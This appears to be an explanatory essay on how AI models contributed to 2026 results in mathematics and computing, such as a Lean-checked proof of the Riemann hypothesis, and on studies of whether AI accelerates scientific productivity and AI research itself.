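4. There they imitated multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over numbers up to X, Claude proposed a chain of length √X, which means a thousand links for X = 1,000,000.

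Near the end, Alpöge says, "Claude far outpaced me". His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result related to Stepanov's method, to 16 November. A person proposed the central association less than six weeks after a rival company announced one of the developments behind it, and a model did much of the work needed to make it work.

The proof is 17 million lines of code for the Lean proof checker, and Alpöge's written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading those pages at five minutes each, 2,000 hours a year, would take about ten years, while checking the proof took about a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that the proof is valid. Several independently written checkers accepted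 the proof, and two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

Models also sped up the checking of a human-written proof. The same day as Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that several readers used AI models to find problems in the draft within about eight hours.

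### Who chose the direction?

The autumn's other large results varied widely in how much people contributed. Torres cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between Alpöge's long, expert guidance and OpenAI's 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt.

An Anthropic model produced a proof that refuted two standard assumptions in theoretical computer science. The first was that deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero (3SUM) requires essentially n² steps. The second was that finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points (APSP) requires essentially n³ steps. In "Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...", Alman and Vassilevska Williams (October 2026) simplified and strengthened the model's proof and lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

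The record for the highest known rank of an elliptic curve has recently risen faster. A curve's rank measures how rich its rational solutions are, and nobody knows whether ranks can grow forever. In 2006 Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28, and the record rose by only one over the next 18 years. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised it from 29 to at least 32. The searches used a technique that Elkies had pioneered, according to "Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits" (Quanta Magazine, November 2026).

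On 2 December Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some closed subspace, other than two trivial ones, into itself. The five-page paper, signed by Claude, shows that the answer is no by building a counterexample. "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?" (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and proof checkers accepted a formal version.

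| Result | What people supplied | What the model supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Share of zeta zeros on the line | A challenge from a non-mathematician | The mathematical choices |
| OpenAI's 377 results | A single prompt, in most cases | The results |
| 3SUM and shortest paths | A simpler and stronger version of the proof | The original proof |
| Elliptic-curve ranks | Elkies's technique | Help with the search |
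| Riemann hypothesis | The ideas to combine, and weeks of guidance | Much of the final argument |
| Invariant subspace problem | Confirmation of the argument | The counterexample |

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that current AI could not have proved the hypothesis alone. He may be right, since Alpöge chose the two ideas, but nobody has run the same model without him. The five-page counterexample weakens the claim that models always need expert direction on famous problems. But METR points out that a simple prompt can hide a lot of expertise, because people have already chosen the problem, trained the model and arranged to check the answer.

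### Does AI make scientists more productive?

The largest study outside mathematics and computing is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026). They used a language model to search 41.3 million papers published from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, and identified 310,957 (0.75%) that applied AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and led their first project 1.37 years earlier.

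These are correlations, and part of the gap could arise even if AI had no effect, because scientists who publish more have more chances to publish an AI paper. Suppose half of a group of scientists have three papers each and half have 30, and AI papers fall at random among them at a rate of 0.75%. If a scientist counts as a user after publishing one AI paper, the users would average about 27 papers and the others about 15. Well-funded laboratories may also adopt AI sooner. Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, and the advantage remained. That makes it more likely that AI helps, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause.

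Most of their data also predates large language models. The most common methods in the sample were older ones, such as support vector machines, which sort data into categories. So the study provides little evidence about machines that propose ideas.

They also found that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics. They represented each paper as a point in an embedding space and measured the distance from the centre of a batch of papers to the furthest paper in it. This distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another. The main reason seems to be that scientists use AI where data is plentiful.

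The distance depends on a single outlying paper in each batch, but AI papers also had lower entropy, which depends on every paper in the batch. A bigger uncertainty is whether science as a whole has narrowed, because the comparison is between AI papers and other papers, and AI papers are still a small minority. If the scientists who wrote them would have studied the same data-rich topics anyway, AI has not narrowed science.

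An experiment could separate cause from correlation, but the results of one that newspapers and economists cited widely should carry no weight. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, reported that a company had given an AI tool to teams among its 1,018 materials scientists in random order, and that those with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. People still cite the figures in arguments about AI and science.

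AlphaFold provides better evidence about cause, because hundreds of thousands of predicted protein structures became available almost at once in July 2021. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) compared proteins that had no known structure before then with proteins that already had one. Basic research on the first group rose by 15% to 40% relative to the second, so AI drew scientists towards neglected subjects. But laboratories kept determining structures by experiment at almost the same rate, and the study found no sign so far that early drug development has moved to the newly described proteins.

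A physicist's experience with Claude suggests one reason why finding more links between fields may not lead to discoveries straight away. In *Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz (2026) describes a toolkit for exact calculations that he built with the model. Because similar calculations turn up in many subjects, Claude found links to ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. The links were often technically correct but of little scientific interest until specialists steered the work towards questions that mattered in their fields.

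### Looking for a flood of papers

Brand's *Where is the acceleration of science?* (June 2026) looks for an acceleration across many fields, using 20 years of records from the preprint server arXiv and the full text of about 70,000 papers. The number of papers in arXiv's artificial intelligence category had more than quadrupled in recent years. Elsewhere, Brand found at most a slight, recent rise.

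Scientists who had posted papers before 2020 had their names on more papers a year than before. But when Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors, the rise disappeared. If two chemists who each used to write one paper a year now list each other as coauthors, each has two papers a year, but together they still produce only two. Papers also contained no more theorems than before. Agents running on GPT-5.4 reviewed 4,800 proofs and found, if anything, slightly more errors in those from 2025, including algebra mistakes that a model could easily have caught. Brand suspects that many authors still don't ask a model to check their work.

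In METR's figures, combinatorics papers on the same server averaged 368 a month in 2025, then rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. Many of Brand's tests stop at 2025, so they could not have detected this rise. A search that ended a few months later might have given a different answer for mathematics.

Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) counts about 80,150 natural-science publications involving AI in 2025, 26% more than in 2024. They made up 5.8% to 8.8% of scientific output, depending on the field. According to the report, experiments have confirmed few AI discoveries. It also found that the best agents scored roughly half as high as PhD-level experts on complete research tasks, but the leading model on one of those tests was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have long since overtaken.

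### Two accounts from Google DeepMind

If AI speeds up AI research, the companies that build it should be the first to notice. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute (Decrypt, "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...", October 2026). One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment.

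However, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in recent gains ("Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases", The News International, November 2026).

Both could be true. If AI models are getting harder to improve, as chips did, AI's help could be large and still only maintain the previous pace of progress. But we would also see a steady index if AI had contributed little, and an interview with an executive is weaker evidence than a measurement. To find out, we would need to estimate how fast the laboratory would have moved with the same people and chips but no AI.

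A large gain in one component can also produce a much smaller gain overall. AlphaEvolve made an important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, that calculation must have originally taken only about 5% of the training time.

### Papers, solutions and uses

Papers are the easiest of these things to multiply, because a model can help write one whether or not it contains anything new. The number of papers can therefore double while the number of good results stays the same. Brand points to a similar gap in software, where Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised the number of lines of code more than tenfold but had a much smaller effect on the number of finished releases. Results can also increase without a matching increase in papers, since OpenAI could release 377 results at once and Alpöge proved the Riemann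 hypothesis without writing a readable paper.

A solved problem needn't have much practical use. The new exponents for 3SUM and shortest paths matter a great deal to theory because they overturn assumptions behind many other results in computer science. But for a list of a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2% of the steps, even if each step takes no longer. Other discoveries are useful only once somebody acts on them, as with the backlog of unfixed software flaws.

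The Navier–Stokes problem came from physics, but Tao (2026) argued a few days before OpenAI's announcement that a solution would not radically change how anyone models the weather or climate. Forecasters already know from experience what their programs can and can't do. He thought the problem was valuable mostly for the ideas mathematicians would develop while trying to solve it, and he feared that a solution generated mainly by AI could spoil it as a source of further advances.

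How serious this is depends on whether people can learn from the machine's proof. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three results from 20 November by how well people have digested them. The proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, is readable. The Navier–Stokes proof follows a broadly clear strategy but needs proper writing up. The Riemann proof existed only as code, and Tao expects digesting it to take some time, though Alpöge is available to answer questions. If mathematicians can extract the new ideas, one solved problem may lead to many more. Until they do, one more problem has been solved, but other number theorists have few new methods to work with.
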